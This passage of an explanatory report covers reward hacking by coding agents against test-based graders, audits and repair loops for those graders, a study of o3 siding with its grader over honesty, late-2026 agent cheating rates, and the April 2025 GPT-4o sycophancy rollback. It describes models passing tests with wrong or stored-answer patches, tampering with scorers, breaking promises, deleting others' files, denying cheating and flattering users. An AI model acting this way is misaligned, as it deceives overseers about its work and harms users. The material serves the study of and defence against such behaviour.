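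RewardBench 2 is an audit set, so the theorem's objection applies to that last result. The retest with 64 answers per prompt also included this method and provides some of the missing evidence. With four of the five reward models, the corrected version chose better answers, winning between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons. With the fifth, it won only 46.2%. Before correction, that model was the only one to score longer answers to the same prompt slightly lower on those questions, so it may not have needed a correction for verbosity, though one case is weak evidence. The retest did not measure other flaws, and it was not independent, since the two papers share three authors.

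## Graders for coding agents: searching for wrong work that passes

Reward models can learn from human judgements to favour length or confident wording. Developers of coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands, can often avoid this by grading the work with a program, usually a set of tests that run the agent's code and compare the results with expected values. Wording doesn't affect the result, but the tests cover only some of what the code should do, so wrong work can pass. However, a tester can run a suspect solution and a correct one side by side to see whether they behave alike, which is rarely possible with an essay.

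### How tests become the reward

During training, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, several times, and the grader runs its tests on each attempt. Attempts that pass get a higher reward, and training makes the actions in attempts with above-average reward more likely. If three of eight attempts pass, two with correct fixes and one with a wrong fix, all three get the same reward and training reinforces them equally. If only the wrong fix passes, training reinforces only that attempt.

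Random grading errors do limited damage because they tend to average out. But Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a weak test rewards the same wrong program every time. Some wrong programs that pass contain honest mistakes on cases no test covers. Others return stored answers for the tested inputs, work correctly only while a test is running, or interfere with the grader.

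Tests can also reject correct work, which teaches a model to avoid such work. OpenAI found this fault in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks that it audited in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Making tests stricter so that they catch wrong work can therefore make them reject correct work.

### Comparing passing patches with the correct fix

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often graders accept wrong work on 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct fix. For each task, it proposed up to three patches (changes to the code) meant to pass the tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran the patches that Claude was fairly confident about.

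Rajan then compared every passing patch with the correct fix. If the changed lines differed, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and Rajan ran the script on both versions. A task counted as hackable if some passing patch gave a different result from the correct fix on at least one input.

Claude Sonnet 4 got patches past the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks, but on three of these the only passing patches were copies of the correct fix, so it hacked 11 tasks (22.4%). The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs, an average of 57.8%, and hacked 35 tasks at least once.

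The tests were the same throughout, so a hackability rate depends on the attacker as well as the grader. It also depends on what the attacker knows. When Rajan withheld the excerpt of the correct fix, Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32.0%, and 31% of its passing patches were the correct fix. That condition is closer to training, where the model doesn't see the fix, although a model in training may get far more than three attempts at a task.

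A patch can also differ from the official fix and still be a valid solution. Counting only differences on inputs described in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% for the weaker attacker and 21.8% for the stronger one. The sample is small, with 49 tasks from two software projects.

Unusually high pass rates on the tasks an audit flags do not by themselves validate the audit, because some tasks are easier to pass by any means, honest or not. Across 134 public submissions to the benchmark, models passed the tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty, but most of this gap arose for that reason. A modest effect of weak tests remained when Rajan pooled three attack runs and compared hackable tasks only with others that the attacker could pass.

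### Wrong fixes in training data

An attack shows what a grader would accept. To find out what graders had already rewarded, Rajan examined the attempts that developers had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent. The developers had kept each attempt because it passed the tests.

Rajan ran 873 patches that were not identical to the correct fix. Of these, 530 behaved differently from the correct fix on some input, and 169 did so on an input described in the bug report. A model reviewed the 169 and classified 60 as wrong fixes, which is 6.9% of the 873. Most of the others differed harmlessly, for example in formatting. After a second model's review, the share was 6.4% counting only patches that both models classified as wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did. No person checked the verdicts. These percentages exclude patches that matched the correct fix exactly, which were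 about 7% of those Rajan could extract, so the share of wrong fixes in the whole data set is probably a little lower.

Rajan found even lower rates of wrong fixes elsewhere, at 2.3% of 384 rewarded attempts from a newer NVIDIA data set and 0.9% of 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted to DeepSWE, a recent benchmark. These are lower bounds, since a fix counted as wrong only if it differed on a stated requirement and several model reviews agreed.

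### Testing the repairs

Adding a model-written test to block an exploit can make the grader reject correct work. Rajan ran 111 such tests on the correct fix, and 105 gave a clear result. Of those, 65 (61.9%) failed on it. Rajan looked closely at a few of the faulty tests, and each had an ordinary bug, such as a wrong import or an expectation that contradicted the documentation.

A model judge was a poor substitute for running the tests. Across four repair runs, execution could check 61 of the judge's verdicts that a test blocked its exploit, and 30 were wrong. Of those 30 tests, 14 failed on the correct fix and 16 passed on both the correct fix and the exploit. In one run, the judge reported that seven of eight hackable tasks were repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

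A useful repair test has to pass on the correct fix and fail on the exploit, and checking both takes little effort. Using both requirements, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the open agent's training data. Each test blocks a known wrong fix, but others may still pass. After the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 could still hack 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

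### Faults that attackers overlook

Attackers usually look for ways to avoid the work, so they are less likely to expose a grader that ignores damage done along the way. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) searched for such faults by adding an unrequested change to correct runs.

AppWorld simulates everyday apps. In one task, the agent has to request payment from coworkers who owe money for a dinner, and a run that sent one request twice still passed. Repeating the last action changed the stored data in five of the 16 task templates tested, and the grader missed the duplicate in two of those five. WorkArena uses office software in a browser. Its form grader passed all 36 runs that filled in an unrequested field, at least when it ran only once, after submission. Neither grader passed a run in which Abrich could confirm that requested work was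 missing or wrong.

The duplicate earns the same reward as the correct run, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. Protecting the grader from interference would not help either, because the agent never interferes with it. In AppWorld, Abrich closed each gap by adding a check on the number of new records. Abrich chose the edits after reading the graders' code, so the results show that these gaps exist but not how common they are.

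Rajan similarly tested graders for scientific tasks by corrupting correct outputs in known ways. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and one of those five gave full reward when key values were missing. A model told to attack tasks from the same benchmark had failed to get past any of the 61 graders it faced, which included four of the five faulty ones.

### An attack-and-repair loop

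Closing one hole can leave others open. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, describe a task with three unrelated exploits. They built an automatic loop that attacks a grader, repairs it and attacks again. They also wanted to know whether a weaker model could prepare graders for stronger ones, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna for most of the repairs and tested the results with stronger models. The loop works as follows:

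1. The system moves the grader out of the agent's workspace into a separate one. It copies across only the files that the grader needs, using a list based on which files a reference solution changes.
2. An attacking model tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It may read the grader's code, an advantage meant to make up for its weakness.
3. A judge decides whether a successful attempt was really a cheat, since the attacker sometimes just solves the task.
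4. A repairing model studies the cheat and proposes a change to the grader, the workspace or the list of files.
5. The repair has to pass three checks. A reviewer rejects it if it weakens the tests or changes the task. Every legitimate solution on file must still pass. Finally, a fresh model that sees only the original instructions has to complete the task.
6. If the repair fails a check, the repairing model gets the reasons and tries again. If it passes, the attacker starts on the new version. The loop ends when the attacker finds nothing more or the rounds run out.

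The fresh attempt in step 5 catches repairs that work only for the stored solutions. In one case, all 11 stored solutions passed, but the repair had omitted from the list a file that a new, equally legitimate solution needed.

Zeng and colleagues tested the loop on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They told stronger models to cheat under three conditions: without help, with hints from published exploits, and with access to the grader's code. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded before and after up to 15 rounds.

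| Model | Cheating without help | Cheating with hints | Cheating after reading the grader | Honest attempts that passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 88.2% → 2.3% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 23.2% → 1.0% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Just moving the grader cut Claude Opus 5's unaided success rate from 69.9% to 30.1%. When the model could read the grader, moving it made little difference, and 96.1% of attempts still succeeded. Repairs lowered that rate to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% at the end, so later rounds still helped, but slowly. When the attacker inside the repair loop could not read the grader, the final rate was 91.2%.

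Dropping all three checks in step 5 lowered the success of informed attacks further, to 57.5%, but honest attempts then passed only 71.2% of the time. A grader that rejected everything would be impossible to hack, so an attack success rate is informative only alongside the pass rate for honest work.

The 63.1% is a reason for caution even if developers hide the grader's code. A model in training can learn much about a grader from which of its many attempts earn reward, so it may know more than the unaided attacker but less than the informed one. The measurements also have weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the attackers and also decided which attempts were cheats, and the 102 tasks were ones that GPT-5.6 Luna could already solve. Zeng and colleagues have not yet trained a model on the repaired graders.

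### Whether leaky graders harm training

Zhang tested the harm directly by training a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. MBPP has about three tests per task, and an extended version adds about a hundred more. Zhang trained the model for 400 steps, rewarding it with either the original tests or the extra ones, and repeated each setup five times.

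Training on the original tests produced 8.4 percentage points more reward. On new tasks scored with the extra tests, these models were only 0.20 points worse than models trained on the extra tests, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75 points. Two other small models also showed no large loss. The inflated reward was therefore almost entirely measurement error and had little effect on ability.

Zhang reviewed all 2,821 attempts that had earned reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones, and found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the rest failed because of faults in the extra tests or similar technicalities. The share of wrongly rewarded attempts did not grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. The weak tests therefore seem to have left existing mistakes uncorrected without introducing new ones.

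Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found much more damage in two environments where a model could make a weak check pass without solving the problem. They started from partly trained models that cheated in about a quarter of their attempts. In the environment that used LeetCode programming problems, cheating rose to between 36% and 56% of attempts, even though the researchers randomly audited a third of the passing attempts and penalised every cheat they caught.

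The kind of leak probably accounts for much of the difference. Zhang's wrong programs were mostly specific to a task and varied even within it, with all 55 differing on the task with the most persistent leak. Training can quickly strengthen a trick that earns reward on every LeetCode problem. The studies also used different models and starting points, and Zhang makes no claims about larger models or longer training, where a model might have more chance of finding a general trick.

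Accuracy on new tasks is also a narrow measure of harm. Rajan cites MacDiarmid and colleagues, who found that cheating learned in production coding environments generalised to wider misbehaviour. Zhang's experiment did not test for this, and honest mistakes that happen to pass may not have the same effect as deliberate cheating.

### Auditing during training

Zhang also found a way to locate leaks before training, using only 16 solutions per task from the untrained model. The tester takes the solutions that pass the original tests and records what share of them fail the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded attempts during training. On tasks that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the others.

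Once training starts, a thorough check may take too many resources to run on every attempt. The developer then has to decide which passing attempts to audit and what reward to give any caught cheating. Li and colleagues worked this out for GRPO, a common training method in which an attempt's effect depends on how far its reward is from its group's average.

In their LeetCode environment, a passing attempt earns 3.5 and a failing one 0.5. Suppose four of 16 attempts pass, all by cheating, and an audit catches all four:

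| Reward for a caught cheat | Group average | Cheats, relative to average | Failures, relative to average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 (no audit) | 1.25 | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 | −0.25 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Giving a cheat the same reward as an ordinary failure stops training from reinforcing it but doesn't discourage it. To discourage the cheat as strongly as a passing reward would have reinforced it, the developer sets its reward to 2b − a, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for failing.

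The choice of attempts to audit also follows from the group average. GRPO often divides the differences from the average by the group's standard deviation. If k of K attempts pass and the rest earn the same lower reward, the push on an uncaught cheat is then:

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk))

With 16 attempts, this is 3.75 for a cheat that is the only one to pass, 1.68 if four pass and 0.56 if 12 pass. Auditing therefore helps most in groups where few attempts pass, and Li and colleagues audited those groups first. In the LeetCode environment, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps, with roughly half as many audits as random selection. In the other environment, an arithmetic game, the method needed 28% as many audits as checking every passing attempt, and accuracy on new problems stayed within about two points.

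This depends on the thorough check being right. If it had faults like those in Rajan's repair tests, correct work would get the extra penalty.

Developers of large training runs have many graders to maintain. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments, each with its own tasks and rewards. They also audited environments for reward hacks and hardened them. The problems they list include leaked reference answers, solutions that agents could recover from the environment, lookup tables and constant answers that earned some reward.

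Avalon-M1 works as an organisation of up to nine agents, all copies of the same model, that share a message board and a single reward. If one agent's cheat raises that reward, training reinforces the actions of all nine. The agents can also read one another's work, which may spread cheating within a task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work, compared with 94% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat. Most agents still copied a cheat when it was labelled as rejected. An overseer who catches a cheat may therefore need to remove it from the shared record as well as reject it.

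As training progressed, Avalon-M1's agents continued to refuse harmful actions but reported problems to humans less often in two of three test scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because nothing in training rewarded such reports, but they did not test that explanation.

### Learning to please the grader

A model trained with a repaired grader might learn only what the new version checks. A model that tries to please its grader behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

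The team trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy does what its documents say the grader rewards, the model is following what it believes the grader rewards. The documents had to describe two conflicting preferences because, when they covered only one party, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

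The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
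| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, on falsifying records, showed a similar pattern, as did harmless choices such as which quotation marks to use in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law, while their behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The trend was weaker and less certain on some tasks, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

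Training models to cheat had a related effect, making them shift further towards the grader's preferred coding style. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, another open model.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party but sometimes failed with the model trained to please users, perhaps because that training had not fully taken effect. The o3 results come from versions without safety training, so they are weak evidence of how often the released model would break a promise, but better evidence of the direction in which this kind of training pushes models.

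A good result on an honesty test is therefore ambiguous, because the model may be honest only when it expects honesty to earn reward. Telling the model in its prompt that the grader rewards something else does not remove the ambiguity, because some models recognised such prompts as tests and sided with the user, expecting that answer to score well. Changing the model's beliefs through training avoids part of this problem but requires access to its weights or a fine-tuning service, which outside testers often lack.

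### Cheating rates in late 2026

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using.

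| Model | Runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

(The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.)

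The differences are far too large to be due to chance, and the low rates suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. But rates vary greatly with the test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked. The evaluation organisation METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI's newer models now have the lowest rates on Gray Swan's tracker, which could reflect better training, a different test or both. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model might still recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

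## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: a launch decision when the tests disagreed

Before releasing a chatbot, a developer runs several imperfect tests and has to decide what to do if the results conflict. In April 2025, OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. The update flattered and agreed with users so much that the company withdrew it within days.

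OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company trained and tested the update and why it went ahead. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions for every conversation, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

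OpenAI said that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, gives a milder example. A user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential".

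### How separate improvements added up to flattery

For each update, OpenAI trains the model on examples of good responses and then uses reinforcement learning, scoring every response with several reward signals. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour, but OpenAI gives no figures for them.

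The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

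An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that making an answer one degree more flattering lowers the reward from the primary signal by 3 points and raises the reward from the other signals by 2. The net effect is −1, so training discourages flattery. Now suppose three proposed changes each raise the reward for flattery by 0.6. Any one of them alone brings the net effect to −0.4, so training still discourages flattery. Two together bring it to +0.2 and all three to +0.8, so training encourages it. The changes don't need to interact, because each removes part of the original 1-point margin against flattery. If each also makes answers more useful, all three will do well in separate tests unless someone measures flattery itself.

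Thumbs data may be especially prone to this problem, because the person who asks the question also judges the answer. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes John Schulman's view that this arrangement probably causes sycophancy. Lambert also infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the ratings and that this model was too easy to overoptimise.

It is unclear how new the use of these ratings was. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not trained on them before. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, describes them as an established part of training. The change may have been using them as a separate reward signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined the update concluded that it gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI also found that memory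 made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

### What each check could detect

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it measured | Result in April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, including on behaviour |
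| Expert testing | Impressions of experienced staff after extended use, known as "vibe checks" | Some testers thought the model felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Small user trial | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked the model |

(The safety result comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who report that only the candidates with the highest intelligence and safety scores reached the user trial.)

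None of the offline evaluations required for a launch tested for sycophancy, even though models were supposed to avoid it under the Model Spec. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on other harms. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress.

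The accounts differ on how clearly the experts warned the company. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had found the model too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If these employees are right, OpenAI had a specific suspicion it could have tested, for example by giving the model bad business ideas and counting how often it praised them.

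The user trial measured approval, which training had just rewarded, so it was not an independent check, even though its ratings came from real users. If a user's approval equals usefulness plus flattery, an update that adds flattery without changing usefulness will score higher in both training and the trial. The trial could not show whether pleasing users was good for them, though it could still detect a model that had learned to exploit errors in a reward model without pleasing anyone.

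The trial also added selection pressure. OpenAI tested a handful of candidates on users and launched one that staff called HH, which stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to return the next day. This was a small best-of-n selection on user approval among models that OpenAI had already trained partly on user approval. Next-day return differs from a thumbs-up, but flattery could plausibly raise it too.

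So the favourable results should have counted for little in judging whether the model was sycophantic. The offline evaluations would probably have looked good either way, and flattery would if anything have improved the trial's results. Expert testing was the check most likely to give a worse result because of flattery, and some of the experts had objected.

OpenAI launched the update because the signals from users were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thinks the biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and user trials over the experts. Lambert is more sympathetic, because AI researchers are used to improving measurable scores, the company had perhaps hundreds of signals to consider, and many models feel strange in ways that are hard to identify. OpenAI does not report how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to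 judge how much weight their comment of "slightly off" deserved. Even so, the comment seems enough reason to delay a routine update for a few days and find out what the testers had noticed.

### What OpenAI promised

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to change how it reviews and announces updates:

- **Blocking launches:** It would formally treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trial looked good.
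- **Expert testing:** Spot checks and interactive testing would carry more weight in the final decision.
- **Better measurements:** It would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, improve its other offline evaluations and user trials, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- **Earlier feedback:** Some updates would go first to users who had volunteered to test them.
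- **Announcements:** It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise matters most because it shifts the burden of proof. In April, the experts needed enough evidence to stop a launch despite good metrics. Under the new rule, a credible concern about behaviour can stop a launch by itself, although somebody still has to decide which concerns are credible.

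In its first explanation, OpenAI had also said it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. This might discourage flattery that people enjoy at first and later resent, but it would not help people who keep enjoying flattery that harms them.

### Whether the review process changed

OpenAI has since started measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is its safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. On a fixed set of prompts, the main version of GPT-5 had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early user trials, the share of sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

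OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when training GPT-5. This was a reasonable way to correct the fault, but OpenAI does not explain in the card whether the same grader scored the evaluation. If it did, the training and the evaluation would share blind spots. The same doubt applies to the real-traffic results, although they show that the improvement extended beyond the fixed prompts.

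Later evaluations concentrated on more serious harms. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI introduced new test sets for emotional reliance and mental health. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported undesirable responses measured during user trials, which had previously measured only what users liked. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance in both offline tests and the trial, although the trial result was uncertain. OpenAI disclosed these results and launched the model.

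By May 2026, the company was also simulating long conversations with difficult users, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). In August, when OpenAI prepared new default models for ChatGPT, these simulations and a user trial gave conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. The share of violations therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant change. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in the user trial, launched the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

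As in April 2025, a favourable user trial outweighed an unfavourable result from another check. This decision was better founded, because the trial tested for the harm in question rather than user satisfaction, and because the simulations are deliberately harder than ordinary use. But a trial can easily miss a rare harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, enough to detect only a very large change in how the model treats them. OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that these measurements have wide error bars.

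The evidence on blocking launches is incomplete. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely, but OpenAI introduced them because of the model's hacking ability and a security incident. The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has no section on sycophancy. System cards describe released models, so they are a poor source on how many models OpenAI held back.

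OpenAI has kept its promise about announcements more visibly. Before the rollback, its *Model Release Notes* described the April update as making "subtle changes" to how GPT-4o responds. Later entries cover even small changes of tone, such as a March 2026 update that reduced teaser phrases like "You'll never believe…". OpenAI had also promised to explain known limitations, but that entry and several others on tone list none.

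Outside researchers have found improvements too, mainly in how the models handle mental health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but it could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. An MIT laboratory found that GPT-5 responded much better in simulated crises but still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly. These findings support OpenAI's claim of progress, though neither study directly measured everyday flattery.

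### Whether a faster rollback would be enough

One could argue that OpenAI needed good monitoring more than a longer review, since it noticed the fault within two days of the full release. Lambert puts the episode at about three and a half days and finds it impressive that such failures don't happen more often. OpenAI expects real use to reveal some problems that its evaluations miss. In June 2025, it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Longer reviews also make users wait for improvements.

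This argument is weaker than it looks, because the rollback did not remove the fault entirely. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. Altman, the chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI did not go back further because that would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. It did adjust the restored model's system prompt, but says that such changes have less effect than training. A milder form of the problem probably remained until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

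Users caught HH quickly because its flattery was absurd and they could post examples. They are less likely to report flattery they believe, and the people it harms most may be the least able to recognise it. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show how much any particular update contributed, but they show why complaints on social media are a poor way to monitor this kind of harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a short failure could reach many people.

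Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticises OpenAI more harshly than Lambert does. It points out that OpenAI went ahead even though it had recognised problems, its Model Spec forbade sycophancy and it had publicly committed to "rigorous measurement". A sycophancy test would also have been a small addition to the process, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Critics also disagree about motive. Lambert thinks OpenAI made a simple training and evaluation error, and reports that people who train model behaviour at leading laboratories are not trying to increase user retention. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that by April 2025 the ChatGPT product team was treating the rate at which users returned as an important measure. Both could be right, because choosing models partly by return rate creates pressure towards retention even if nobody in training intends it. That pressure continued in October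 2025, when the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

A sycophancy test might not have settled whether to launch the update, however. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had one but asks what it would have shown. A single score such as 0.145 means little until someone compares it with the scores of earlier models and with human judgements of the same answers.

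### A frozen sample across releases

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a way to make that comparison at every release. Although Jarmak designed it for coding agents, it could be adapted to a chatbot:

1. Choose a fixed sample of tasks that covers the main kinds of use, and fix the procedure for generating answers.
2. For the first release, record a proxy score and an expert judgement for every answer, and measure how closely the two agree.
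3. Before looking at the next release, decide which statistic to compare and how to calculate its uncertainty.
4. Give the next release the same tasks, have experts judge the answers by the same rules, and compare the agreement with the baseline.
5. If the agreement has weakened by more than chance would explain, investigate, and stop using the proxy to approve releases until the cause is clear.

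The sample has to stay fixed because a baseline that changes with each release can hide gradual deterioration. Comparing HH with GG could have shown OpenAI only a modest increase in flattery, since GG was already too flattering. A fixed baseline from 2024 might have revealed the combined change.

Suppose OpenAI had kept a fixed set of 200 prompts, and the correlation between the user-approval score and the experts' ratings was 0.6 at baseline. A fall to 0.3 in the next release would be unlikely to be due to chance, but a fall to 0.5 would be within the margin of error, treating the ratings for the two releases as independent. With three experts per answer and five minutes per rating, each release would take 50 hours of expert time.

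To test for flattery, a tester should compare the average approval score and the average expert rating, as well as checking how the two measures correlate. If an update made every answer equally more flattering, the approval score might rise by the same amount for each answer, and the expert rating might fall by the same amount for each. The averages would then move in opposite directions while the correlation stayed the same. The correlation can also weaken while the average expert rating rises, as happens among the top scorers in the best-of-100 example, so a weaker correlation is not by itself a reason to reject the release.

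A weaker correlation alone doesn't show whether the model has found a loophole, the experts have become stricter, or some of the data is missing. Jarmak warns against responding by raising the score needed for approval, because that puts more selection pressure on a proxy that may already be failing.

There is little direct evidence that the method works in practice. Jarmak built a related check for software migrations but has never run it on live data. The check blocks headline results from being published if evaluation scores no longer track whether code changes survive for 30 days. Testing a chatbot on single answers to fixed prompts would also miss faults that develop over long conversations or depend on what the model remembers about a user.

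A frozen sample also becomes outdated. OpenAI noted in May 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so a sample from 2024 might have contained few of the conversations where flattery does the most harm. Jarmak recommends separately reviewing whether the sample still resembles current use. If it doesn't, the developer should openly end that series of scores and start a new one, so that nobody compares scores from different samples.

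OpenAI has since developed a method, called Deployment Simulation, that keeps test coverage current. A candidate model writes new answers to recent real conversations, and the company looks for new kinds of failure and estimates how often each would occur. The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI tested the method on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before seeing data from real use, and the method still worked. Because the conversations change over time, the method is better for finding new faults than for tracking an old one, so a developer would have reason to use a frozen sample as well.

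## The US dairy breeding index: fifty years of revised weights

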